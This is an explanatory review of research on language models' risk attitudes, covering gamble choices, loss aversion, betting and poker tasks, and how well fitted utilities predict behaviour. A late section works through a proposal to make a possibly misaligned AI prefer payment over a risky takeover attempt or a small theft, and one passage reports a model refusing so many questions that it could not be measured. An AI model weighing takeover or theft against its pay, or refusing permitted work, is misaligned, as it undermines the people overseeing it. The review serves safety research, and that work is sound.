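The results seem to contradict each other, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the scales measure. The reasoning models Ge and colleagues tested behaved almost like expected-value maximizers, the models in the job simulations resembled an average person, and the models Li and colleagues tested appeared to distort probabilities more than people do.

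### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues built all their questions from three pairs of options:

| Option A | Option B | Higher expected value | Prospect theory's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A (33.0 against 32.6) | A |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | Sure 3,500 | A (4,000 against 3,500) | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B (0.8 against 0.7) | A |

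The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's median utility exponent of 0.88 and weighting parameter of 0.61. If the amounts are losses and the same curve applies, every entry in the last two columns switches to the other option. Prospect theory and expected value therefore favor different options in two of the three pairs, whether the amounts are gains or losses. That selection of questions helps explain why people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of an expected-value maximizer.

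Each model answered 324 versions of these questions. The versions presented the amounts as gains or losses, put either option first, and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical argument. Some stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Each person answered six questions.

The seven commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1.00 with those of an expected-value maximizer. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), these correlations were below 0.5. Correlations within each group were above 0.8, so the conversational models departed from expected value in similar ways, but mostly not in the ways that people did. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices had the highest correlation with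 people's, at 0.42, and the reasoning models were less like people than the conversational models were.

Swapping the options or recasting gains as losses barely changed the reasoning models' choices but often changed the conversational models' choices. People looked more like the reasoning models. However, the consistency index only compares the share of choices each option gets in different versions, so choosing by coin toss would get a perfect score. A group of people who disagree can therefore look consistent even if many of them change their choices between versions.

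Replacing stated odds with lists of past payoffs made the conversational models' choices much less like those of an expected-value maximizer and more like people's. The commercial reasoning models changed less, but the open-weight reasoning models changed a lot. Using a list takes more arithmetic than using a stated probability, which is hard for a model that has to answer with a single letter. Longer lists brought many models' choices closer to maximizing expected value.

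People moved in the opposite direction, choosing more like an expected-value maximizer when they saw past payoffs. Chance may have made some of these questions easier. In the first pair, the expected values differ by 0.36, but the averages of two random lists of 20 payoffs typically differ by about 12. So one option could look clearly better in the lists but almost equal to the other when Ge and colleagues stated the odds.

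Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. The prompts asked for a letter plus an explanation, so a model could choose before explaining. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order mattered, and they did not ask people for all the same explanations.

Comparisons of open-weight models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning separates the reasoning group from the conversational group. The general version of Qwen2.5 7B is in the conversational group, while its mathematical version is in the reasoning group. But the conversational version of Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is in the conversational group even though it was trained from a checkpoint of the reasoning version. Since past training in reasoning was not enough in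 that case, the difference may depend on whether the model still works through a problem before it answers. Testing one model with reasoning switched on and off would help to separate the two explanations.

### Acting on reported risk

The study of three jobs tested people and models on work tasks instead of gambles. In the navigation task, they steered a drone across a grid while a hidden wind pushed it sideways. In the triage task, they assigned an urgency level to a patient whose vital signs were changing. In the investment task, they divided a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility. They rated the danger of each situation from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their actions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest).

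The researchers then fitted a curve E(x), which gives the average category of action at each level of reported risk x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An agent's risk attitude is the area under this curve:

score = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

The score runs from 1 to 5. An agent scores 3 if its actions fall steadily from category 5 at no reported risk to category 1 at the maximum reported risk.

The agent never values an outcome with a stated probability, so this score is neither a utility function nor a probability weighting function. It also depends on how the agent uses the 0–100 scale. Suppose two nurses agree on the urgency level for every patient, but one rates the danger at 80 where the other rates it at 40. The nurse who says 40 gets a more cautious score because that nurse takes the same protective action at a lower reported risk.

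The task rules also affect the score. The triage task penalized assigning too little urgency more heavily than assigning too much, so an agent that maximized its expected points would look cautious. In the navigation task, the danger rating came after the flight, so a bad flight could raise the rating of a route that had seemed safe at the start.

The six models' scores fell in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* attributes the narrow band to alignment training, a later stage that adjusts a model's behavior to human feedback and may average over the preferences of many people. The study could not test this explanation because it included no models without such training.

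Part of the difference in range comes from comparing 6 models with 100 people. If both groups' scores came from the same normal distribution, the gap between the lowest and highest scores would average 2.5 standard deviations for 6 models and 5.0 for 100 people, so the models' range would be about half as wide. Comparing standard deviations would avoid this problem, though the estimate from six models would still be imprecise.

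Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in navigation and the most cautious in triage and investment. The study reports perfect agreement between the rankings only after leaving Grok out. With all six models, the rank correlation between navigation and either of the other tasks is 0.33. Grok was also less predictable within a task. When its reported levels of risk in triage were similar, it chose its most common action 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

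### Probability distortion in a betting task

Li and colleagues tested risk-taking with the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which a computer hides a coin in one of ten boxes. The player sees how many boxes are red and how many are blue, guesses the color of the box with the coin, and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points. The player wins the amount of the bet if the guess is correct and loses it otherwise.

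All five models nearly always guessed the more common color. People did so less reliably, especially when the split was 6 to 4. People bet about a quarter of their points at 6 to 4 and substantially more as the odds improved, while the models adjusted their bets less. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% of their points at every split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%.

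Li and colleagues treat the lack of adjustment as a deficiency, because in people it can be a sign of addiction or depression. But an agent that maximizes its expected points should bet 95% at every split, since the odds always favor the more common color. The instructions told players to maximize their points. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its points would instead choose the bet b that maximizes

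p ln(1 + b) + (1 − p) ln(1 − b),

where p is the chance of winning. The best bet is b = 2p − 1, which is 20% at 6 to 4, 40% at 7 to 3, 60% at 8 to 2 and 80% at 9 to 1. People's bets followed roughly this pattern, so both the human bets and the reasoning models' bets fit expected utility with undistorted probabilities.

The fitted model nevertheless classifies o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as strongly risk-seeking. Its measure of risk aversion, ρ, sets how much weight the agent gives to the points it would have left after a loss, and a ρ of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. The median person's estimate was 6.4, compared with 0.009 for o4-mini and 0.002 for DeepSeek-R1. Because the scale's midpoint is logarithmic utility, an agent that maximizes expected points appears strongly risk-seeking. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore compatible with Ge and colleagues' classification of it as close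 to an expected-value maximizer.

A similar problem affects the finding that models distort probabilities more than people do. Leaving aside any preference for one color, the fitted model assumes that the agent guesses a color with

P(guess) = p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α),

where p is that color's share of the boxes. It then uses the same number as the agent's perceived chance of winning. The average α was 2.93 for people and between 4.33 and 4.99 for the models, and the fitting procedure did not allow values above 5. At a split of 6 to 4, an α of 2.93 gives a 77% chance of guessing the more common color, and an α of 5 gives 88%.

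An agent that always guesses the more common color pushes α toward the limit, even if it judges the odds perfectly. The higher estimates for models may therefore only mean that the models guessed more reliably. The human estimate of 2.93 also suggests a problem with the scale, because it implies that people treat a 60% chance as 77%, whereas most studies of gambles find that people weight it at less than 60%.

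### Loss aversion

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* estimated loss aversion from choices between sure amounts and 50/50 gambles, with wins and losses of £0.20 to £12. Nine models each completed 30 runs of 90 choices in June 2026. Their estimated loss-aversion coefficients (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with human benchmarks of 2.25 from Tversky and Kahneman and an average of 1.96 from a later meta-analysis. Assuming linear utility, a person with a λ of 1.96 would need a possible win of £19.60 to accept a 50/50 gamble that could lose £10. The models would need £8.80 to £15.90.

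The study tested no people, and the human benchmarks come from studies that used different questions and amounts. The models' choices are still hard to reconcile with strong loss aversion. Five of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) accepted the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. The corresponding rates were 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 73% and 21% for Llama 3.1 70B.

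Some estimates of λ don't reflect attitudes to losses. Most models usually took the sure option when the expected values were equal. A model that maximizes expected value but refuses the gamble in a tie will appear to have a λ slightly above 1, which could explain GPT-5 nano's estimates of 1.005 to 1.04. No theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well. It took the gamble 32% of the time when the gamble was better and 23% when it was worse, so its λ has little meaning.

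By contrast, Li and colleagues found that four of their five models were more loss-averse than people. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw from four decks and learn from experience which ones pay best. The average λ was 0.72 for GPT-4o and between 1.17 and 1.87 for the other models. For people, the average was 1.10 and the median only 0.59, far below the benchmarks from described gambles.

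The low human estimate may result from how the fit divides the response to a loss between λ and the curvature of utility. The average utility exponent was 0.32 for people and between 0.82 and 0.95 for the models. Before λ is applied, a penalty ten times as large as a reward counts about twice as much with an exponent of 0.32 and about nine times as much with an exponent of 0.95. The task also mixes attitudes to loss with learning, since a player may return to a bad deck either because they forget old penalties or because they don't mind losses. The estimates from described gambles are therefore better evidence about loss aversion. In those estimates, loss aversion is usually weaker in models than in people, although Wang and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.01 to 4, with three of the seven at a limit of the search.

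### The shift toward risk neutrality

Newer models are generally closer to risk neutrality, and so less like people. In the token gamble that Mikaelson and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, close to the 7.2 that corresponds to Tversky and Kahneman's median student. GPT-5.6 had a certainty equivalent of 9.49.

Most of the change came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Mikaelson and colleagues ran both models with built-in reasoning switched off and gave them the same mix of prompts with and without a written explanation. Longer reasoning before answering therefore cannot explain this shift, although training newer models to reason may also have changed how they answer without reasoning.

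Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using bare gambles, tokens and realistic scenarios. In every family except GLM, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often. On bare gambles, the newer Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models were close to risk neutral for all the amounts and spreads tested. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors, and Kimi changed little.

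Stories also influenced newer models much less. Mikaelson and colleagues counted how many of 21 scenarios and token games changed a model's answer from what its choices on bare gambles predicted. They found 11 for Claude Sonnet 4, 10 for GPT-4o, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for DeepSeek V3. For each of their successors, they found at most one, a scenario about investing teachers' pensions. Among replies in which GPT models chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that did not engage with the story at all rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

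Claude Opus 5 was an exception to this trend. It gave up more than 20% of the expected value in 6 of the 13 realistic scenarios, and was most cautious when its own autonomy or influence was at stake. One scenario offered it a choice between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. The gamble has an expected value of 45, but in one reply Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14. Its stated reason was that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake.

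This choice may have little to do with risk, since an agent that saw no benefit in more autonomy, or preferred less of it, would also turn down the gamble. The pension scenario has a similar problem. Opus 5 argued that a shortfall would harm retired teachers more than a surplus would help them, which is a reason for concave utility over returns and is consistent with expected utility theory.

Opus 5.5 departed from the trend in a different way, by refusing so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues could not measure its risk preferences. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the trend and was close to risk neutral in most scenarios, although it gave up the largest share of expected value when the stakes reached millions of dollars.

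### Older models and alignment training

An earlier paper, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025), gave several families of now outdated models questions from experiments on human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences and more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Advances within those families may have made models better at reproducing the human choices in their training data. Since then, developers have trained models heavily on problems with a calculable answer, and a gamble with stated odds looks like such a problem.

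Alignment training may push models toward caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in the researchers' measure of ethics reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Risk attitudes varied widely across the 50 models, which suggests that alignment training does not give all models nearly the same attitude.

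Ge and colleagues tested Olmo 3 models after successive stages of training and found no systematic effect of either tuning on preferred answers or reinforcement learning. In the versions that reason, the fitted choice parameters barely changed between these stages when the prompt stated the odds. They changed much more when the prompt listed past payoffs, but in no consistent direction. These findings are compatible with Ouyang and colleagues' result, because training on preferred answers need not emphasize harmlessness and a modest change in caution can go unnoticed with only three pairs of options. In the second pair, for example, the choice changes only if the certainty equivalent of the 80% chance of 5,000 falls from 4,000 to below 3,500.

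If training for reasoning moves models toward expected value and training for harmlessness makes them more cautious, different balances of the two could explain why GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 differ so much. But nobody outside the companies knows how the two models' training differed, and Mikaelson and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

### How to read the conflicting results

Many of the differences between studies of risk aversion come from whether the model could calculate. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, mostly using single-token answers to questions about portfolios. Wang and colleagues found sharply curved utility after telling models not to reason or not to calculate. Models that could reason about simple gambles usually came close to maximizing expected value. These results come from different ways of using a model, so averaging them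 would not give its true risk attitude.

The results depend just as much on the questions. A model can look rational on easy gambles even if it has habits that would affect its choices between nearly equal ones. In Ge and colleagues' first pair, the expected values differ by only 1%, so a slight preference for the first-listed option can decide the answer. Real decisions about pensions or patients also involve consequences that the stated amounts leave out, and a model that doesn't account for those consequences looks risk neutral.

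The best-supported conclusion about current reasoning models covers only simple gambles with stated odds and modest stakes. On these, most models choose by expected value more often than people do, and show less risk aversion and loss aversion. Opus 5 is a partial exception on even gambles and a clear exception in realistic scenarios. The evidence comes mainly from comparing models with expected value or with published human results, because the largest matched experiment used only three pairs of options.

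### Probability weighting in current models

Very little is known about how current models weigh probabilities. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* and Mikaelson and colleagues used only 50/50 gambles, which can show at most how much weight a model gives a 50% chance. If GPT-5.6 values tokens linearly, its switch between 9 and 10 tokens puts that weight between 0.45 and 0.50. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for people gives 0.42, but even this small difference depends on the assumption of linear utility.

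Ge and colleagues' choices set a stronger limit. GPT-5.1 nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value when the prompt stated the odds. With a power utility function, two of those choices require

w(0.8) × 5,000^a > 3,500^a and w(0.2) × 4^a > w(0.1) × 7^a.

With Tversky and Kahneman's median γ of 0.61, the first inequality holds only if the exponent a is at least about 1.4, and the second only if a is below about 0.6. No exponent satisfies both, so power utility with the median student's weighting curve does not describe GPT-5.1. Both inequalities can hold only if γ is at least about 0.79, which means a much weaker inverse S, no distortion, or distortion in the other direction.

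The same choices do not allow a much more precise estimate of γ. Ge and colleagues estimated a utility exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81 for GPT-5.1, which means slightly concave utility and mild inverse-S probability weighting. Yet the 95% intervals in their appendix exclude both estimates, running from 1.28 to 1.35 for the exponent and from 1.14 to 1.22 for γ. Values in those ranges would mean convex utility and S-shaped weighting. An exponent of 1.33 with a γ of 1.16 predicts the same choice in every pair as the published estimates.

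The human estimates are even less certain. Ge and colleagues report an exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79 for people, and conclude that people and most models have similar risk preferences and probability weighting. But the intervals run from 0.32 to 3.59 for the exponent and from 0.01 to 2.21 for γ. When the researchers fitted a version of the theory with a single noise parameter and explicit loss aversion, the human exponent fell to 0.04 and γ to 0.13. The similarity therefore depends on the choice of formula. The raw choices are better evidence, and they differ greatly between people and reasoning models.

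The largest gap in these comparisons is at small probabilities. The lowest chance of a prize was 10% in both Ge and colleagues' pairs and the lists that Wang and colleagues used, but people overweight chances most, proportionally, when they are well below 10%. Mikaelson and colleagues prioritize very small chances of extreme gains or harms for further tests because these matter most for safety.

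## Predicting decisions outside the test

A utility function that predicts someone's answers to new gambles may still fail to predict what they do with a pension fund. Psychologists check whether different tests of a trait agree with one another and whether they predict behavior outside the test. In people, lottery measures of risk preference agree poorly with other tests, and few studies have examined whether they predict such behavior.

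### How well tests predict what people do

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. They sorted the measures into three kinds:

| Kind | Example | Reliability | Average correlation within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
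| Stated willingness | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Number of drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavior in a task | Choosing between lotteries, or pumping up a simulated balloon | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not due to random error. Correlations between different kinds of measures were about 0.1 or lower, so people's choices in a task account for roughly 1% of the variation in what they report about themselves.

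Random error explains part of these low correlations. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.25, their expected correlation cannot exceed √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25, even if they measure the same trait, so an average of 0.20 is close to the limit. The limit for a task and a self-report of willingness to take risks is about 0.39, far above the observed 0.1. These limits are rough because they use averages. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in correlations. Tasks and self-reports therefore seem to measure largely different things.

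*Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes an analysis of 39 measures with similar results. A single general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variation, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 over six months. But explaining choices between lotteries also required a separate factor.

The design of a task can also affect who looks cautious. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and numeracy reported being slightly more tolerant of risk. In behavioral tasks, the correlation between these abilities and risk taking averaged zero, but it varied widely with the design of the choices. For example, if the risky option is the better one in most questions, people who make careless errors will look more cautious than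 they are.

Asking people how willing they are to take risks may predict their conduct better than a lottery task does. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey by Dohmen and colleagues in which about 22,000 Germans rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The ratings estimated people's overall tendency to take risks fairly reliably. Ratings for separate areas of life, such as health, driving and money, correlated at about 0.5. By contrast, a 2014 review by Holt and Laury found little evidence that choices in lottery tasks explain people's reported willingness to take risks in ordinary life.

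Even asking people directly how willing they are to take risks may add little once researchers know more about them. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) asked 760 people how often they did 19 risky things. General willingness to take risks predicted the answers when used alone, but not after the researchers included impulsivity and sensation seeking. Willingness to take health and social risks still helped predict them. The answers were also self-reported, so the study does not show how well any of these measures would predict hospital visits or investment losses.

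A researcher can put the same question to a language model repeatedly until random error is negligible. Low reliability therefore cannot explain a failed prediction, as it can with people.

### When the stated amounts leave something out

Ouyang and colleagues report that models keep their risk attitudes across tasks, as does *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with thirteen realistic scenarios, each a choice between a guaranteed amount and a 50/50 gamble. Six were about medicine, investment, farming, public transport, education and conservation. The other seven were about an AI system's own computing power, reputation, energy budget, training data, tools, autonomy and reach.

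Most models stayed close to risk neutrality in nearly all of the thirteen scenarios, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the investment scenario. Opus 5's choices between bare gambles predicted its position in all eight token games to within 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 is risk neutral, but underestimated its caution in nine of the thirteen scenarios.

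In the investment scenario, the model manages a pension fund for public school teachers. One investment guarantees a return, such as 5.5% a year for ten years. The other returns 12% or 2% a year with equal chances, an average of 7%. In one published reply, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6%, although it had calculated that the gamble would produce more money on average. It reasoned that the fund owed fixed pensions and that the teachers had not agreed to the risk.

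Annual rates are a poor guide to the final balance. Ten years at 12% multiplies the money by 3.11, and ten years at 2% multiplies it by 1.22. The average is 2.16, the same as ten years at a steady 8.0%. A manager who maximized the expected final balance would therefore turn down a guaranteed 7.5%, and would look risk-seeking on a scale that treats 7% as neutral.

Obligations can have the opposite effect. Suppose the fund needs 5% a year to pay every pension in full, and the manager cares only about the chance of doing so. Any guaranteed return of at least 5% is certain to succeed, while the gamble succeeds half the time, so the manager switches to the guaranteed return at 5%. A power utility function fitted to that switch would have an exponent of about 0.05, making it extremely curved. If the gamble's better return rose from 12% to 30%, the fitted function would predict a switch at 8.1%,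 but the manager would still switch at 5%.

In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 unreviewed decisions in every 100 over a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. A larger number may not be better here. In the prompt, the low outcome happens if errors in the governance framework trigger a safety review. Opus 5 took this as a sign that the framework was unreliable, and reasoned that 80 unreviewed decisions might be the more worrying outcome because nobody would catch the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the numbers and chose the gamble, which averages 45, over a guaranteed 34. The published replies are to different offers, but a model that wants more autonomy and rejects 34 has even more reason to reject 14.

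A choice without any risk, such as one between a guaranteed 14 and a guaranteed 30, could show whether Opus 5 wants more autonomy at all. In the pension scenario, a tester could add that a reserve will cover any shortfall. If the caution came from the fund's obligations, it should then disappear.

Mikaelson and colleagues found three kinds of reasons in cautious replies: later consequences missing from the numbers, differences between an amount and its value, and legal or moral duties. But models sometimes raised the same considerations and then chose the gamble, so these features of a scenario are not enough to predict the choice. The written reasons also may not have determined the choice.

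### Why thresholds gave stable answers

Models gave stable answers when a low outcome had an explicit consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this stability to the model following a single rule. A model that decides the bridge must stay open can accept any guaranteed amount that keeps it open, however the prompt is worded.

When the outcome is a plain quantity, such as revenue, the model has to decide each time whether to maximize it or hold back for some unstated reason, and a small edit to the prompt can change the decision. In an agricultural policy scenario, for example, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximize the outcome.

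Stable answers to threshold questions may not predict other decisions. If the fund in the earlier example needed 6% a year instead of 5%, the manager would switch at 6%. A utility function fitted to the old answers would still predict a switch at 5%, even though the manager's goal had not changed.

### Preferences that did not work as incentives

Utilities fitted to a model's choices can predict its other choices without predicting how hard it will work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or enacting different policies. Utilities fitted to these choices with Mazeika and colleagues' method predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

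The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, the researchers paired an entry written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges, who did not know which was which, compared 8,400 pairs in both orders.

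The same procedure also measured the effect of other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the first version won, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
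| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the instruction to make an effort did in 25. The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognize it. A larger gap in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

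This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility as a measure of motivation, but weaker evidence that the preferences have no effect on behavior. The models had no particular reason to believe in the sponsor, and a model may put the same effort into any task unless the prompt asks for more. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may affect what a model chooses to do more than how well it does it.

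A utility function fitted to gambles shows which gambles an agent prefers, but it doesn't imply how hard the agent will work for money. Even if moving from $10 to $11 adds more utility than moving from $1,000 to $1,001, the agent won't necessarily work harder for a dollar when it has $10 than when it has $1,000.

### Risk-taking in poker

Most tests of risk preference involve no opponents and no memory of earlier rounds. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em. They recorded how often each model chose to put chips into the pot before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself and another 30 against the five other models.

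Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18% to 23% of hands when playing against copies of themselves, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. Differences between models were larger than differences between sessions. Four models played much the same at the mixed tables, but GPT-5.4 entered more hands and Gemini entered fewer. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands at those tables and Gemini won 8%.

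Rong and colleagues then increased the larger of the two forced bets in steps from 10 to 200 chips, while every player started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more cautious on both measures, GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. A model that started with fewer chips than the others also usually became more cautious, but Gemini did not.

These playing styles are stable, but they reflect skill and beliefs about the other players as well as attitude to risk. A risk-neutral player should bet more often against opponents who fold easily, which could explain GPT-5.4's change at the mixed tables. The measures of success, the share of hands won and the average size of a win, leave out losses, so they do not show whether entering 45% of hands was reckless or profitable.

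The study also included no lottery test that could be used to predict poker play. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the more cautious players, yet it was only slightly risk-averse on Mikaelson and colleagues' bare gambles. One model cannot establish a pattern, and even with all six, a correlation between lottery scores and poker play would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

### Matching an assistant to its user

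An assistant that acts for a user needs a rough idea of that user's attitude to risk in the kind of decision it is making. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against getting this from hypothetical lotteries, because such choices are a poor guide to real ones and different methods even rank people differently. They recommend questions that resemble the actual decision. One of their examples compares two flight plans:

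- a 40% chance of a 14-hour journey and a 60% chance of a 16-hour one
- a 40% chance of an 8-hour journey and a 60% chance of a 20-hour one

Both average 15.2 hours, so an assistant that minimizes expected travel time has no basis for choosing between them. The user's answer shows how they feel about the spread in travel times.

Their proposal first uses the 0-to-10 question to sort users into five broad classes. An assistant would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight, the middle group three hours before, and the boldest users one hour before. It would then adjust to each user's choices and feedback within a single domain, without applying what it learned about flights to investments or health. The results of Asp and colleagues support combining a general question with learning in each domain, because the general question had some predictive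 value on its own, while willingness to take health and social risks mattered mainly for behavior in those areas.

Precise utility curves would add little here, but the developer also has to measure the assistant, because a "cautious" setting is useful only if the assistant behaves cautiously in the user's domain. With a model like Opus 5, the developer has to test each domain. If a model treats every scenario as arithmetic, the developer should check whether describing the user's attitude to risk changes the model's choices at all.

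### Whether an AI would accept a sure offer

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a use that needs much more from the measurement. It argues that companies should train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, and pay them for their work. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might then prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt to seize control. The proposed utility function for wealth w in dollars is

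u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means more risk aversion. This function levels off, so even control of the universe has a utility of no more than 1.

Suppose that α is 0.01, and that the AI thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it expects to receive a promised payment x with probability q, it prefers the offer when

q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

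| Chance the AI gives to being paid | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |
| 100% | $70 |

An AI's trust that an offer will be honored matters as much as its utility function. If the AI turns down an offer, a researcher has to measure its beliefs separately to find out whether the offer was too low or the AI doubted the promise.

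The shape of the utility function at very large amounts is also crucial. Agent A from the earlier examples, with u(x) = √x, is clearly risk-averse but would demand a quarter of the takeover's prize even if payment were certain. An AI with the levelling-off function and an α of 0.000001 would be almost risk neutral about $1,000, and its risk premium for a 50% chance of $100,000 would be only 2.5% of the expected value. Yet it would accept about $3.94 million at 51% trust. A test at ordinary stakes would barely distinguish this AI from one that no affordable payment could satisfy.

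Current models do not appear to have this kind of utility function by default. The four frontier models gave up between 8% and 24% of the expected value on the gamble that paid $5 million or $15 million, while an agent with an α of 0.000001 would give up 43%. The models were answering hypothetical questions about dollars, so this comparison is weak evidence of what they would do with real resources.

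Probability weighting matters when a takeover is unlikely to succeed. If an AI with an α of 0.01 gives the takeover a 1% chance and is certain of being paid, about $1 is enough for it to prefer the payment, assuming it doesn't weight probabilities. If it weights them as Tversky and Kahneman's median student did, it treats the 1% chance as 5.5%, and the payment needed rises to about $5.70. Tests with only 50/50 gambles cannot show how an AI weights such small probabilities.

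Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem, because the AI would prefer a small theft that is almost certain to succeed over a larger but less certain payment for work. In Forethought's example, an AI can work for a 51% chance of $394 or steal for a 99% chance of $10. With an α of 0.01 it works, but above about 0.07 it steals. A developer therefore needs an upper and a lower limit on α, though the acceptable range is wide.

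Forethought suggests training a model on prizes below $1,000 and testing it on prizes up to $100,000 to see whether its attitude to risk stays the same. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training a model's character could make it risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The models had 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether their preferences were coherent enough to secure their cooperation. No experiment can safely offer a model a real chance of taking control, so predicting what a model would do with that chance always requires extrapolation.

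### A test of the predictions

The fitted functions are worth using outside the test only if they predict new decisions better than a simple rule does. The natural rival is to choose the option with the higher expected value, with some allowance for noise. A researcher could compare them as follows:

1. Fit the utility and weighting functions to bare gambles with chances from 5% to 95%, and then fix every estimate. With power utility, the predicted position between the worst and best outcomes does not depend on the unit, so a fit to dollars also gives predictions for hospital beds. The noise should be a share of the distance between those outcomes for the same reason.
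2. Write decisions in a new domain, concentrating on those where the two rules disagree. If a model values a 50% chance of 100 at 45, the rules differ only for sure amounts between 45 and 50. On a list running evenly from 0 to 100, the expected-value rule would get 95% of the answers right and the difference would hardly show.
3. Record both sets of predictions before collecting any answers. Use several wordings and both orders of the options.
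4. Score each rule by the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the observed choices. The best possible score comes from predicting the observed shares exactly.
5. Repeat the comparison with an agent that acts in a simulation, where nobody labels the options "A" and "B" or states their expected values.

Suppose a model takes the sure amount in 75% of its replies, where the fitted functions predicted 80% and the expected-value rule predicted 30%. The fitted functions score −0.570 and the expected-value rule scores −0.992, while the best possible score is −0.562. The fitted functions therefore achieve 98% of the possible improvement over the expected-value rule. If they had scored below −0.992, the expected-value rule would have predicted the replies better.

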